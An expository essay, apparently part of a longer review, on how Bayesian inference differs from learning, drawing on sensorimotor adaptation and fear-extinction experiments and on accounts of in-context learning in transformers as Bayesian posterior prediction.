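Still, the statistician's description might leave out what happened in the learner. *Differentiating between Bayesian parameter learning and structure learning* (Rutar, Colizoli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who moves between two desert cities. The front yards were brown in the old neighbourhood but are green in the new one, and the newcomer attributes this to recent rain. A week later, the newcomer sees a neighbour replacing a lawn and realises that the grass is artificial. Most people have heard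 of artificial grass, so the idea was already in the latent space. But it hadn't occurred to the newcomer as an explanation, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify when it should.

We could therefore apply the strict criterion to the explicit space, so that people learn when they start to consider a hypothesis they hadn't been considering. This is closer to what we mean by having a new idea, but it is hard to detect from outside. Suppose an observer gives the coin with two tails a prior probability of one in a million and splits the rest between the original two coins. After ten tails its probability is 0.2%, after twenty it is 68%, and after thirty it is 99.95%. The observer's forecasts would change quite suddenly, as if the idea had just occurred to them, though they had been considering it from the first toss.

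### The cost of the strict criterion

If learning requires an addition to the latent space, almost nothing counts as learning. The observer who raises the estimate of a coin's bias from 0.5 to 0.714 is only inferring, because the Beta(2,2) prior already covers every possible bias. A child who acquires the shape bias as Kemp and colleagues' models do is also only inferring, because those models start with a prior over how much the members of a category vary. If synapses encode parameters, as Friston and Parr propose, and the prior allows each parameter a range of values, then even years of piano practice count as inference, because they only shift probability within that range.

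The criterion has a different problem if it refers to the explicit space. An observer with a Beta(2,2) prior gives some probability to every range of biases from the start, so it has no new hypotheses to add. A cruder observer keeps a single best guess and adjusts it after each toss, each time to a value it hadn't been considering. Both might watch the same tosses and end up with similar forecasts, yet only the cruder one would count as learning. Rao and Ballard's network would also count, because it works with one set of connection strengths at a time, but a fully Bayesian version, with a probability distribution over all the strengths, would not.

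It is more reasonable to treat adding hypotheses as one kind of learning among others. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* uses a three-way division much like Friston and Parr's, but counts choosing a structure as learning too. Having a new hypothesis may not even be enough for learning. Someone who wonders for a moment whether the coin has two tails, and then sees it land heads, has had a new idea but hasn't learned that anything about the coin is unusual.

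The strict criterion doesn't help separate a network's training from its use either. Perfors notes that a neural network's architecture and learning rule also define a hypothesis space, which can include a vast range of continuous functions. Training searches that space for a good function but doesn't enlarge it. If learning had to enlarge the latent space, a transformer would learn neither in training nor from its context. If a hypothesis only has to enter the explicit space, a transformer could learn from its context without any change in its weights, provided that the examples added a task to that space. To find out whether they do, we would need to know which tasks its training prepared it for and whether it can go beyond them.

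## How do experiments on people and animals separate the two?

Experimenters can't observe which hypotheses a person or an animal is considering, so they have to work out from behaviour what has changed. Someone who lifts a suitcase clumsily on Monday and smoothly on Tuesday may have formed a more accurate memory of its weight, or may just have recognised the suitcase sooner and used an existing memory in time.

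### Several memories for one arm

Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, built a model of arm movements that separates these possibilities. In their COIN (contextual inference) model, the learner has a separate memory for each context, such as each of several objects that differ in weight. Each memory is an estimate of the context's state, for example the object's weight or the force on the hand. The learner infers the current context from what it sees and feels. It also assigns some probability to a context it has never encountered, using an open-ended prior like the Chinese restaurant process.

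Before each movement, the learner averages its memories:

motor output = the sum, over all contexts, of the context's probability × the estimate stored for it

After the movement, it revises the probabilities and corrects every memory:

correction = revised probability of the context × Kalman gain × prediction error

In the full model, memories can also fade or drift between movements.

Heald and colleagues distinguish proper learning, which creates or changes a memory, from apparent learning, which changes the output while the memories stay the same. Suppose a learner has one memory for a force that pushes the hand left and another for a force that pushes it right. The stored estimates are 0.8 and −0.8, where 1 and −1 would cancel the forces completely. If the leftward force has a probability of 20%, the output is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.8), or −0.48. If a cue raises that probability to 80%,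 the output becomes 0.48, which is apparent learning because neither memory has changed. Proper learning occurs if the leftward force then arrives with a strength of 1, which is 0.2 more than the stored estimate. If the learner becomes 90% sure of the context and the gain is 0.3, the correction is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2, which raises that memory from 0.8 to 0.854.

### Bringing back an old adaptation

To find out which kind of learning people rely on, Heald and colleagues had them hold the handle of a robot and reach for a target 12 centimetres away. The robot could push the hand sideways with a force that grew with the hand's speed. On "channel" trials, stiff virtual walls kept the hand on a straight path, so there was no error to correct, and the robot measured how hard the person pressed against the wall. A score of 1 meant the person pressed hard enough to cancel the robot's sideways force,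 and 0 meant no adaptation.

Eight people made 50 reaches without a force, 125 with a force in one direction, 15 with the opposite force, and then 150 channel trials. The opposite force brought their adaptation back to near zero. During the channel trials, adaptation rose again towards the level that suited the first force, then declined. Earlier experiments had also found this rise, which is called spontaneous recovery. On the COIN account, people's memory of the first force had hardly faded, and they soon inferred that the force was probably back because it had been present on most of the earlier trials.

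The older dual-rate model explains the same rise without contexts. It adds two processes, a fast one that learns and forgets quickly and a slow one that does both slowly. Suppose that after the opposite force the slow process is at 0.4 and the fast one is at −0.4, so they cancel. If the slow process keeps 99% of its value from one trial to the next and the fast one keeps 60%, forgetting alone raises their sum to 0.35 within five trials.

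Another eight people therefore followed the same schedule, except that the original force returned on the third and fourth channel trials. In the dual-rate model, these two trials mainly raise the fast process, which would lose 92% of the gain over the next five trials, given the figures above. In the COIN model, the two trials are strong evidence that the old context has returned, so the old memory is used again and adaptation declines only as that memory fades.

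Adaptation rose sharply after the two trials, fell for a while, and then stayed above zero until the end of the experiment. Heald and colleagues compared the models using a score that measures fit, with a deduction for extra parameters. COIN had seven parameters and the dual-rate model had five. A difference of 4.6 in a single participant's scores counted as strong evidence. Summed over participants, the difference favoured COIN by 302.6 for spontaneous recovery and 394.1 for evoked recovery, and COIN did better for six of the eight people in each group. Adding a third process to the dual-rate model didn't remove the mismatch.

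A second experiment tested whether inference about context also controls proper learning. Twenty-four people learned that one visual cue went with a leftward force and another with a rightward one, or the reverse. The researchers then gave them single trials on which cue and force could conflict, and measured how much each trial changed adaptation under the first cue. The change was largest when both cue and force matched the first context, smallest when both matched the second, and in between when they conflicted. Before training, these changes did not differ significantly. So the two kinds of learning are separate quantities in the model, but they aren't independent, because a memory changes only to the extent that the learner thinks its context applies.

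### Apparent learning can last

People usually adapt faster to a force the second time they meet it, even if their behaviour returned to normal in between. Researchers had generally attributed this effect, called savings, to a higher learning rate. Heald and colleagues simulated savings with parameters fitted to their own 40 participants, and reproduced another laboratory's results without further fitting. In the simulation, the first exposure made the learner expect the force to return, so it used the old memory sooner. Neither the Kalman gain nor the stored estimate explained the faster adaptation.

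The word "apparent" is a little misleading here. How often one context follows another is a parameter of the COIN model, and the learner has formed a lasting estimate of it. But the memories whose changes count as proper learning hold estimates of states, because the strength of each force can drift. By Friston and Parr's division, the learner in the savings experiment has learned something about the contexts, while correcting a memory of a force is only inference. The COIN model's distinction between changes in a memory and changes in its use is therefore different from the distinction between states and parameters.

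### When an expected shock stops

According to the COIN model, a force that builds up gradually doesn't prompt a new memory, because the old one can adjust to the small errors. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested a similar idea in rats. A rat that has heard a tone end in a shock will freeze when it next hears the tone. If the tone then comes many times without a shock, the rat freezes less, which psychologists call extinction. But the fear often returns after time passes, or after a shock without a tone (reinstatement). Traditional theories have trouble explaining this, because they assume the rat learns a single association between tone and shock, which extinction should have weakened.

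Gershman and colleagues suggest that the rat infers a *latent cause*, a hidden situation that determines which events go together. When the shocks stop abruptly, the rat concludes that a new cause is active and learns that this cause brings no shocks. The old association survives, and the fear returns when the old cause seems to be active again.

For example, suppose that after three shocks a rat gives a new cause a prior probability of 1/4. The old cause predicts a shock with probability 0.95, and a new cause predicts one with probability 0.5. If the next tone brings no shock, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a new cause to 0.77. If the old cause's prediction had already fallen to 0.5, the missing shock would leave the probability of a new cause at 0.25, and most of the update would go to the old association. Continuing to give some shocks may therefore help weaken a fear memory.

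On the first day, every rat heard three tones that ended in a shock. The next day it heard 24 more, on one of three schedules:

- standard: no shocks
- gradual: shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so that the gaps grew longer
- reverse: shocks with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so that the gaps grew shorter

All the rats heard the last nine tones without shocks. The researchers tested 47 rats for spontaneous recovery 30 days later. They gave another 32 rats two shocks without a tone the day after extinction and tested them the day after that. The table gives the average percentage of the tone's duration that the rats spent freezing, at the end of extinction and at the test.

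| Schedule | Test 30 days later | Test after two shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 → 28 | 13 → 54 |
| Gradual | 30 → 22 | 26 → 32 |
| Reverse | 27 → 34 | 23 → 56 |

In both experiments, the change was significantly smaller in the gradual group than in the other two groups combined. Since the gradual and reverse groups received the same number of shocks, that number alone can't explain the difference.

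The evidence for spontaneous recovery is weaker than the evidence for reinstatement, because fear in the standard group rose by only four points. When Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) corrected an error in their analysis, in *Corrigendum*, they also reported that freezing had risen between the end of extinction and the next day in both the gradual and the reverse group, but not in the standard group. This is odd if the gradual schedule had weakened the old association, because the rats were more afraid the next day and less afraid a month later. The reinstatement result is much larger, but the gradual group also froze less before the tone began in that test, so part of the difference may be fear of the box.

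Later experiments support the effect within limits. In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, rats that received steadily weaker shocks, instead of rarer ones, showed less return of fear than rats whose shocks stopped abruptly. The benefit disappeared if the shocks weakened in a jumbled order, dropped at once to the lowest intensity, or were weakened in a different setting or several days after the original conditioning. In people, *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement* (Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues, 2015) reports a benefit with 31 participants, who saw a virtual spider and scorpion and received blasts of air. Another human study, *The effect of gradual extinction training*, was inconclusive because the gradual group still expected the unpleasant event when extinction ended.

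### Jumps and drifts

The rat experiments assume that the same error can mean different things. Two online experiments, with 30 people in each, tested this more directly. A star in the middle of a ring sent out beams, and before each one the participants placed a paddle where they expected it to land. The average direction of the beams was hidden. In the first experiment, it had a 1 in 16 chance of jumping on each trial and otherwise stayed the same. In the second, it drifted on every trial by a random step with a standard deviation of 15°. The participants knew which kind of change to expect. In both experiments, the spread of the beams also switched occasionally between standard deviations of 10° and 30°, and participants could choose a wide paddle, which was safer but worth fewer points, or a narrow one.

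Suppose an observer knows the spread is 10° and is sure of the average direction up to the latest beam. If the direction can jump anywhere on the ring, a beam that lands 20° from that average implies only a 3% chance of a jump, so the best estimate moves by less than 1°. A beam 40° away implies a 93% chance, and the estimate moves by 37°. If the direction drifts instead, the Kalman filter settles at a gain of 0.75, so the same two errors move the estimate by 15° and 30°. If the direction can jump but the spread is 30°, a beam 40° away implies only a 3% chance of a jump.

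The researchers built Bayesian models that made the same calculations under different assumptions about how the direction changed. They compared the models with each person's learning rate on every trial (the distance the paddle moved divided by the error). People's learning rates rose steeply with larger errors when the direction jumped, but stayed fairly level when it drifted, except for very small errors. The jump model fit all 30 people better than the drift model did in the first experiment, but only three of the 30 in the second.

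People could also tell a jump from a rise in the spread, although both produce large errors. In the first experiment, they switched to the wide paddle for about ten beams after the spread increased, but for only about two after a jump.

A "learning rate" measured in this way can change without any learning in the narrower senses. The average direction and the spread are states because both vary over the task, and participants knew from the instructions what kind of change to expect. They inferred what had just happened and adjusted their predictions. The experiments don't show how people would discover whether a quantity jumps or drifts, which would be closer to learning the structure of a model.

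### Learning that doesn't show

In a simulation, researchers can inspect what an agent has learned as well as what it does. FitzGerald and colleagues used a simulation to explain a puzzle about dopamine. Dopamine release resembles a signal that drives learning from rewards, yet many studies have found that animals and people with too little dopamine still learn, although they perform badly.

In their model, dopamine represents precision, here the agent's confidence in its beliefs about what to do. They simulated a loss of dopamine by holding this precision at 0.1 for 32 trials, and repeated the simulation 256 times. The agent's choices hardly depended on which action was more rewarding, so anyone who counted correct choices would have concluded that it had learned nothing. But its estimates of the chances of winning had become accurate. When they restored normal precision at trial 33, it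 performed comparably to an agent that had never lost dopamine.

The result follows from the model's design, since precision doesn't appear in the equations that update the parameters. The simulation therefore shows how such a loss would look to an observer, but it doesn't show that brains work this way. The simulated agent also kept acting, more or less at random, and so gathered evidence about both actions, whereas a real animal that stopped acting would have nothing to learn from.

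Too much dopamine did affect what the agent learned, but only indirectly. The researchers raised precision to 16 at the end of every trial on which the agent chose an action that was never rewarded. The agent wrongly inferred that it had won, because winning was the best explanation for such high precision. The learning rule worked normally on this false inference, and over 48 trials the agent came to prefer that action to one that was rewarded half the time.

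### A different model, a different division

COIN attributes the rise in adaptation during spontaneous recovery to a change of context, while the dual-rate model attributes it to a change in the memories themselves. To test whether their method could distinguish the models, Heald and colleagues generated artificial data from each and fitted both models to it. When COIN had produced the data for spontaneous recovery, the method wrongly picked the dual-rate model 36.3% of the time. For evoked recovery, which adds two trials with the old force, this error fell to 2.5%. The method never picked COIN when the dual-rate model had produced the data.

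Heald and colleagues' model does better than the dual-rate model, but it has other rivals. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard theory of conditioning in which associations change in proportion to the error, to explain how cues come to control people's movements. The basic rule doesn't produce savings or spontaneous recovery, but variants of similar models do, by adding processes with different rates or letting the learning rate change with experience. If savings comes from a higher learning rate, people adapt faster because their memories change faster, and what Heald and colleagues call "apparent" learning would be proper learning.

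Some rival models are hard to distinguish from COIN because they share features with it. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* points out that both its own model and COIN allow silent updates, which are internal changes with no immediate effect on behaviour. If such changes happen, behaviour during training isn't enough to determine what a person has learned, and the experimenter needs a later test to reveal it.

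Applying a model to a new experiment also requires extra assumptions. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* uses COIN to simulate a one-minute break as 15 trials without feedback. If the prediction fails, that assumption might be wrong rather than the idea that people infer contexts.

The beam experiments are less vulnerable to this problem, because no single rule for turning errors into updates could produce both patterns of learning rate. But people might have used two rules of thumb, such as "ignore small misses and respond to big ones" for jumps and "always follow the beam" for drift, and so behaved much like the Bayesian models without calculating the probability of a jump.

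### Tests that could decide

If an old memory has only gone out of use, it should return after a brief reminder and then last about as long as it did before. The evoked recovery experiment tested both predictions. The sudden return alone would have been weak evidence, since a fast enough learning process could also produce it, but the dual-rate model failed to match the persistence afterwards.

A distracting task separates learning from inference less decisively, although it also seems to interrupt inference without changing memory. In an earlier experiment, people who did a working memory task straight after the opposite force showed recovery from the first channel trial. Heald and colleagues explain this by supposing that the task erased people's estimate of the current context but not their knowledge of how common each context was. The dual-rate model also predicts this immediate recovery,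 because in the dual-rate example, erasing the fast process would change it from −0.4 to 0 and raise the output at once to 0.4.

For the rats, a transfer test could be more informative. Under the gradual schedule, each shock was followed by a longer run of safe tones than the last. A rat might have learned that shocks in that box were becoming rarer, and so reacted less to the two unannounced shocks, even though its original association was as strong as ever. Testing the tone in an unfamiliar box would help to distinguish this from a weakened association. If the association has weakened, the rat should show less fear there too, whereas a belief about shocks in the first box might not carry over. The inconclusive human study was designed to test whether fear returns after a change of setting, but it couldn't do so because the fear hadn't gone away.

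Experimenters could also block plasticity while behaviour is changing, as Hattori and colleagues did in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice. If rats still stopped freezing during extinction when the synapses that hold the fear association couldn't change, a change in that association could hardly be the explanation. If the rats kept freezing, the result would be harder to interpret. A latent-cause model allows the brain to store the probabilities of the causes in synapses rather than in neural activity, and if those are the same synapses that hold the fear association, blocking plasticity would block inference as well as learning.

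## What does a fixed network infer when it conditions on a context?

Nobody knows exactly what prior a person or a rat brings to an experiment, so researchers have to guess it from behaviour. With an artificial network, engineers can set the prior by choosing the training data, then calculate what an ideal Bayesian observer would predict.

Suppose they want a network that predicts tosses of coins from a mint, and the biases of the mint's coins follow Beta(2,2). Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe how to train one. The engineers repeat these steps many times:

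1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Draw a new coin from the mint.
3. Toss it repeatedly, and have the network forecast each toss from the ones before.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the network's log loss.

The log loss on a toss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the result that occurred. If the network puts the chance of heads at 0.8, its loss is 0.22 when the coin lands heads and 1.61 when it lands tails. The network receives only the tosses, never a coin's bias.

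### Why log loss favours the Bayesian forecast

Imagine a million of these coins, each tossed ten times. About 94,000 of them will land heads exactly eight times. Those coins have many different biases, but the network can't tell apart two coins that gave the same tosses, so it has to make the same forecast for both. About 67,000 of the 94,000 coins, or 71.4%, will land heads on the next toss. The network's average loss on that toss depends on its forecast:

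| Forecast of heads | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignoring the tosses) | 0.693 |
| 0.8 (the proportion of heads so far) | 0.619 |
| 0.714 | 0.598 |

The best forecast is 0.714, which is also what Bayes' rule gives for eight heads and two tails. Nobody had to apply the rule to get it, because coins biased towards heads are more likely to land heads eight times and so make up a larger share of the 94,000 than of the million. Ortega and colleagues explain that Bayes' rule has, in effect, already filtered the training data.

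The same reasoning applies to any collection of tasks. Let θ be the task, C the context, x a new question and y its answer. The forecast with the lowest average log loss is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, C) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | C) dθ

The first factor inside the integral is the forecast of someone who knew the task. The second is the posterior over tasks given the context, so the integral is the posterior-weighted average of these forecasts. For the coin, θ is the bias, there is no question x, and the integral equals 10/14. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gives a version of the theorem in which only this averaged forecast minimises the loss.

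*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned the argument into a practical method. A statistician writes a program that generates artificial datasets from some prior, then trains a transformer to predict one answer in each dataset from the rest. Given a real dataset, the trained network, called a prior-data fitted network, approximates the posterior predictive distribution in a single pass. For one family of smooth curves, statisticians can calculate the exact answer, and the network's forecasts and margins of error were almost indistinguishable from it. No exact formula was available when the smoothness and scale of the curves were also unknown, but the network still did better than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times as fast.

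More recent theory separates the errors that training can remove from those it can't. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, measure a network's average squared error and split it into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's forecast and the ideal one. The posterior variance is the remaining uncertainty about the task, which depends on the context, not the network. For coins from the Beta(2,2) mint, the posterior variance averages 0.05 before any tosses, 0.014 after ten and 0.002 after a hundred. A network that used the right formula for a different mint, one whose coins are equally likely to have any bias, would have a Bayes gap of 0.001 on the Beta(2,2) coins after ten tosses. Better training could remove that gap, but the posterior variance of 0.014 would shrink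 only with more tosses.

Wakayama and Suzuki also prove an upper limit on the Bayes gap, and this limit falls as the number and length of the training sequences grow. Their proof covers a simplified transformer that gives every example in the context equal attention, so it doesn't establish the title's claim for transformers in ordinary use.

The log-loss argument shows which forecasts training favours, but a network will produce them only if its architecture can compute them and training finds suitable weights. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, point out that prior-data fitted networks, which ignore the order of the examples, have trouble counting identical inputs because attention takes averages. For example, 8 heads in 10 tosses and 80 heads in 100 have the same average, but the ideal forecasts are 0.714 and 0.788.

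### A function that never changes

After ideal training on the Beta(2,2) mint, the network computes

forecast of heads = (heads + 2) / (tosses + 4)

The formula and the weights that compute it are the same for every coin. The output still depends on the coin, because the counts of heads and tosses come from the context.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM to predict tosses of coins with every bias equally likely. The ideal forecast for the probability of heads on the next toss is then (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). They plotted the network's memory states as tosses came in, and the states formed a grid much like a diagram of the possible counts, in which heads then tails leads to the same point as tails then heads. The network had apparently learned to store the counts in its activity without being programmed to count.

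The weights store what the network learned about the mint in training. After eight heads in ten tosses, a network trained on the Beta(2,2) mint forecasts heads on the next toss with probability 0.714, and one trained on the mint with equally likely biases forecasts it with probability 0.75. If every coin in training had been fair, the ideal network would forecast 0.5 after any sequence of tosses.

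A function that never changes may still be able to learn. An observer who updates a Beta(2,2) prior by Bayes' rule forecasts heads with the same formula, (heads + 2) / (tosses + 4), after every toss. Even ordinary training is a fixed procedure for turning the starting weights and the data into new weights. If a fixed rule ruled out learning, no system that followed a rule could learn. To decide whether a system learns, we have to look at how its forecasts change as the rule receives more evidence.

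As the network accumulates evidence about the bias, each toss moves its forecast by a smaller fraction of the error than the toss before. An estimate of a parameter behaves this way, and θ is a parameter in the sense that it stays fixed across the tosses in one context, though it varies from sequence to sequence in the training data. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe much of the history of statistics as a move from models with one θ for everybody to models in which θ depends on the group or the situation.

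The two roles suggest that the network learns in a limited sense. It can learn a coin's bias from its context, in the sense that evidence about the bias accumulates there, but it learns nothing lasting about the mint. Suppose that after training, the mint starts making only coins that land heads 90% or 10% of the time. After one of these coins lands heads on its first toss, the chance of another head is 0.82, but the network forecasts 0.6. If the engineers clear its memory between coins, it will still forecast 0.6 after the first head from the thousandth coin. A person who tossed the same thousand coins would have noticed the change long before then.

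### From coins to documents

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suggest in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that documents serve as the tasks in language-model training, which has no explicit step for drawing a task. In their theory, each document has a hidden concept that determines how one word leads to the next. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the text well, a network has to infer the concept from the preceding text.

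Suppose the context reads "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". The examples fit the biography concept, so the posterior shifts towards it and the network predicts "Polish". Xie and colleagues describe this as the network "selecting" the concept.

Such a context differs from ordinary text, because a biography rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still become as good as possible with enough examples, if each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps can obscure. Suppose each example is four times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and each jump is at most twice as probable under the rival. Every example then at least doubles the odds on the right concept, and ten examples raise them by a factor of at least 1,024. If a jump could be eight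 times as probable under the rival, more examples might make the predictions worse.

The proof assumes that the network matches the training distribution perfectly and that the concept is one of those behind the training documents. In experiments on a small artificial dataset, both transformers and LSTMs improved with more or longer examples, and the concepts in the training data were crucial. However, larger networks also did better than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

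When the true task isn't among those in training, the posterior can still give sensible forecasts. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on wavy curves and sloping lines, and it then predicted waves that sloped slightly. The exact posterior does the same because it averages over waves and lines, and the average can have a shape that no single hypothesis has.

Averaging doesn't always help. In another example from the 2024 paper, the prior allows only two coins, which land heads 30% or 60% of the time, but the actual coin is fair. The forecast is 0.45 before any tosses and 0.498, almost exactly right, after five heads and five tails. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the posterior has settled on the 60% coin, which is the closer of the two to fair, and the forecast is 0.600. An ideal network trained on those two coins would therefore get worse as its context grew from 10 tosses to 100, and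 no context could make its forecast settle on 0.5.

### Learning to infer

A prior-data fitted network performs amortised inference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training takes a lot of computation, but the network acquires its rule for inference once and then reuses it. Friston and Parr contrast this with inference that optimises beliefs afresh for each case, and note that researchers sometimes call amortisation "learning to infer".

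Predictive processing normally uses the second kind of inference. Rao and Ballard's network, for example, adjusts its estimate of the hidden causes of each image until the errors shrink. This takes several rounds of activity, yet people recognise some objects within about 150 milliseconds. *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines both kinds in one simulated network. Upward connections in the hierarchy give a quick first guess at the causes, and downward predictions help refine it round by round. The upward connections are trained on the refined estimates, so the first guess improves for familiar images and the network needs fewer rounds. Tschantz and colleagues call both the guess and the refinement inference, and use "learning" for the slower changes to the parameters.

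Applied to a transformer, this usage suggests that all the learning happened in training and the context only triggers the result. Müller and colleagues followed it in 2021, calling a pass through the trained network "(Bayesian) inference, as opposed to the training". But by 2024, Müller and colleagues were describing in-context learning as "learning in a single forward-pass".

The word "triggers" would suit a network that had stored a separate answer for every context. The small LSTM could have done this, because it trained on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. Ten tosses have only 1,024 possible outcomes, and even the rarest would have appeared about 36 times on average. A hundred tosses have more than 10³⁰ possible outcomes, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A network that forecasts well on the rest must have acquired a way to work out the answer.

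Training also can't have given the network any specific information about a coin minted after training ended. Training supplied the prior, which gives a first forecast of 0.5 for that coin, and the method for updating that forecast. Only the tosses in the context can show that the coin favours heads.

Calling the process amortised inference doesn't rule out that it is learning. The term describes how the network gets from the data to a posterior, whereas our question is partly about what the posterior is for. Someone who works through Bayes' rule on paper and someone who has practised until the answer comes immediately can both find out that a coin is biased.

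### One long update?

Another argument against dividing training from context is that an ideal Bayesian observer treats the training data D and the context C alike as evidence, and its forecast, p(y | x, C, D), depends on all of it. Bayes' rule gives the same result whether the evidence arrives all at once or in two parts. It would then be arbitrary to call the first part learning and the second inference just because engineers stopped training the network between them. Fan gives this argument some support by treating two ways of using examples, putting them in the context and training the weights on them, as different approximations to the same Bayesian predictor.

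Gradient training, however, is not exact Bayesian updating. Suppose a network stores its forecast of the probability of heads in a single weight, which starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Heads followed by tails takes the weight to 0.75 and then 0.375, while the reverse order takes it to 0.25 and then 0.625. A Bayesian observer with a Beta(2,2) prior returns to 0.5 in either case, because the order of the tosses doesn't affect its final forecast. Smaller steps would reduce the network's dependence on order but not remove it.

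Training on the same data twice causes a similar problem, because the weights move further, as if the second pass were new evidence. A Bayesian observer who made this mistake with eight heads and two tails would count 16 heads in 20 tosses and forecast 0.75 instead of 0.714. This matters less for large language models, which typically see their training data only once, as Müller and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. But training also ends with one setting of the weights, whereas a Bayesian observer would keep a probability distribution over all possible settings.

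The log-loss argument still holds, because it concerns which forecasts training favours, not how the weights come to produce them. A network could learn the formula (heads + 2) / (tosses + 4) through a process that isn't Bayesian and still apply it perfectly. In the ideal case, the network's response to its context therefore follows Bayes' rule more closely than its training does.

The argument also leaves out the difference between evidence about one coin and evidence about the mint. Ten tosses in the context can move the network's forecast from 0.5 to 0.714. The same tosses, added to a million training sequences as one more coin, would hardly affect it. An ideal observer also distinguishes between this coin and others from the mint, but on reading the context it would revise its opinion of both the coin and the mint. It would then carry its revised opinion of the mint over to the next coin,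 which the fixed network can't do.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) examined how far a prompt, a sequence placed before the rest of the context, can replace further training. They trained transformers and LSTMs on flips of coins with every bias equally likely, then tried to adapt them to new collections of coins. An ideal network is easy to adapt to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails, it gives heads a probability of 21/102, or 0.206, and further flips change that probability only slowly.

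No sequence of tosses in a prompt can make the network forecast as if each coin had one of two extreme biases. Suppose each new coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. After six heads and four tails, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the 20% coin, so the chance of another head is 0.765. Without a prompt, the network forecasts only 7/12, or 0.583. A prompt would need equal numbers of heads and tails to keep the initial forecast at 0.5, as this mixture of coins requires. But five of each would lower the forecast after the ten new tosses to 12/22, or 0.545, and a longer balanced prompt would bring it even closer to 0.5.

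Genewein and colleagues confirmed that training the weights on the mixture can solve the problem. They also tried "soft" prompts, which are lists of numbers that don't correspond to heads or tails. These worked much better than ordinary prompts of the same length and could even turn an untrained network into a good predictor, but they couldn't adapt the trained network perfectly to the mixture. A soft prompt changes the forecasts by putting the network's activity into a useful state. It isn't evidence about a coin in any ordinary sense, since no coin could produce it.

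Despite the failure with two coins, a context could carry evidence about a mint if the training were different. If the training sequences had come from many different mints, with several labelled coins in each sequence, then by the log-loss argument training would favour a network that used the first few coins to infer what kind of mint they came from. What a network can learn from a context depends on what varied between sequences during training. The idea of one long update describes an observer whose prior covers every level at once, and a network has such a prior only to the extent that its training provided it.

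### Predictions without a parameter

A network's forecasts could match the formula for coins exactly even if the network didn't represent a coin's bias. The formula contains two counts and no θ, and the urn that gains a matching ball after every draw gives the same forecasts without any hidden bias. A theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s explains why this is possible.

The theorem concerns exchangeable sequences, which *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines as sequences whose joint probability never changes when their members are reordered. Coin flips are exchangeable under the coin formula. For example, heads, heads, tails has a probability of 2/4 × 3/5 × 2/6, or 0.1, and tails, heads, heads has a probability of 2/4 × 2/5 × 3/6, which is also 0.1. The flips are not exchangeable under the forecaster that always moves halfway, because it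 gives these two sequences probabilities of 0.047 and 0.078.

De Finetti proved that if a sequence of heads and tails can continue forever and is exchangeable at every length, there is exactly one prior p(θ) for which

P(sequence) = ∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ p(θ) dθ

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails. A forecaster whose probabilities meet this condition predicts exactly as if it were estimating the fixed bias of a coin, starting from that prior. This holds whatever goes on inside the forecaster.

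The sequence has to be able to continue forever. Suppose a bag contains one ball marked heads and one marked tails, and someone draws both, one after the other. Heads then tails and tails then heads each have a probability of 1/2, so the order doesn't matter. But two heads are impossible, and any prior over coins that allows one head also gives two heads some probability.

The theorem supports describing tasks by a hidden θ. Fan assumes that the examples of a task are exchangeable and uses a result of this type to justify the formula for contexts. Real transformers don't fully meet the exchangeability condition, because the order of the examples can affect their predictions. Fan treats these order effects as departures from the ideal predictor.

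The theorem also weakens any argument that a network represents a parameter because its forecasts are Bayesian, since θ may exist only in our description. Looking inside the network helps less than we might hope. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with ideal Bayesian predictors and found that they behaved similarly and that their internal workings were also similar, in the sense that each could approximately simulate the other. But an ideal predictor of coin tosses needs only the counts of heads and tails. Those counts determine both the posterior, Beta(heads + 2, tails + 2), and the number of balls of each kind in the urn. A researcher who found the counts in a network's activations could describe them as an estimate of a bias or as a tally.

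If the network uses the counts only to forecast the next toss, it is hard to see what would make one description right and the other wrong. The case that it estimates the coin's bias would be stronger if it also used the counts to output a measure of uncertainty about the bias, or to compare the biases of two coins. In a network that only forecasts, evidence accumulates as it would for someone learning a parameter, but the forecasts can't establish that the network is learning one.

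## Do trained transformers update as a Bayesian would?

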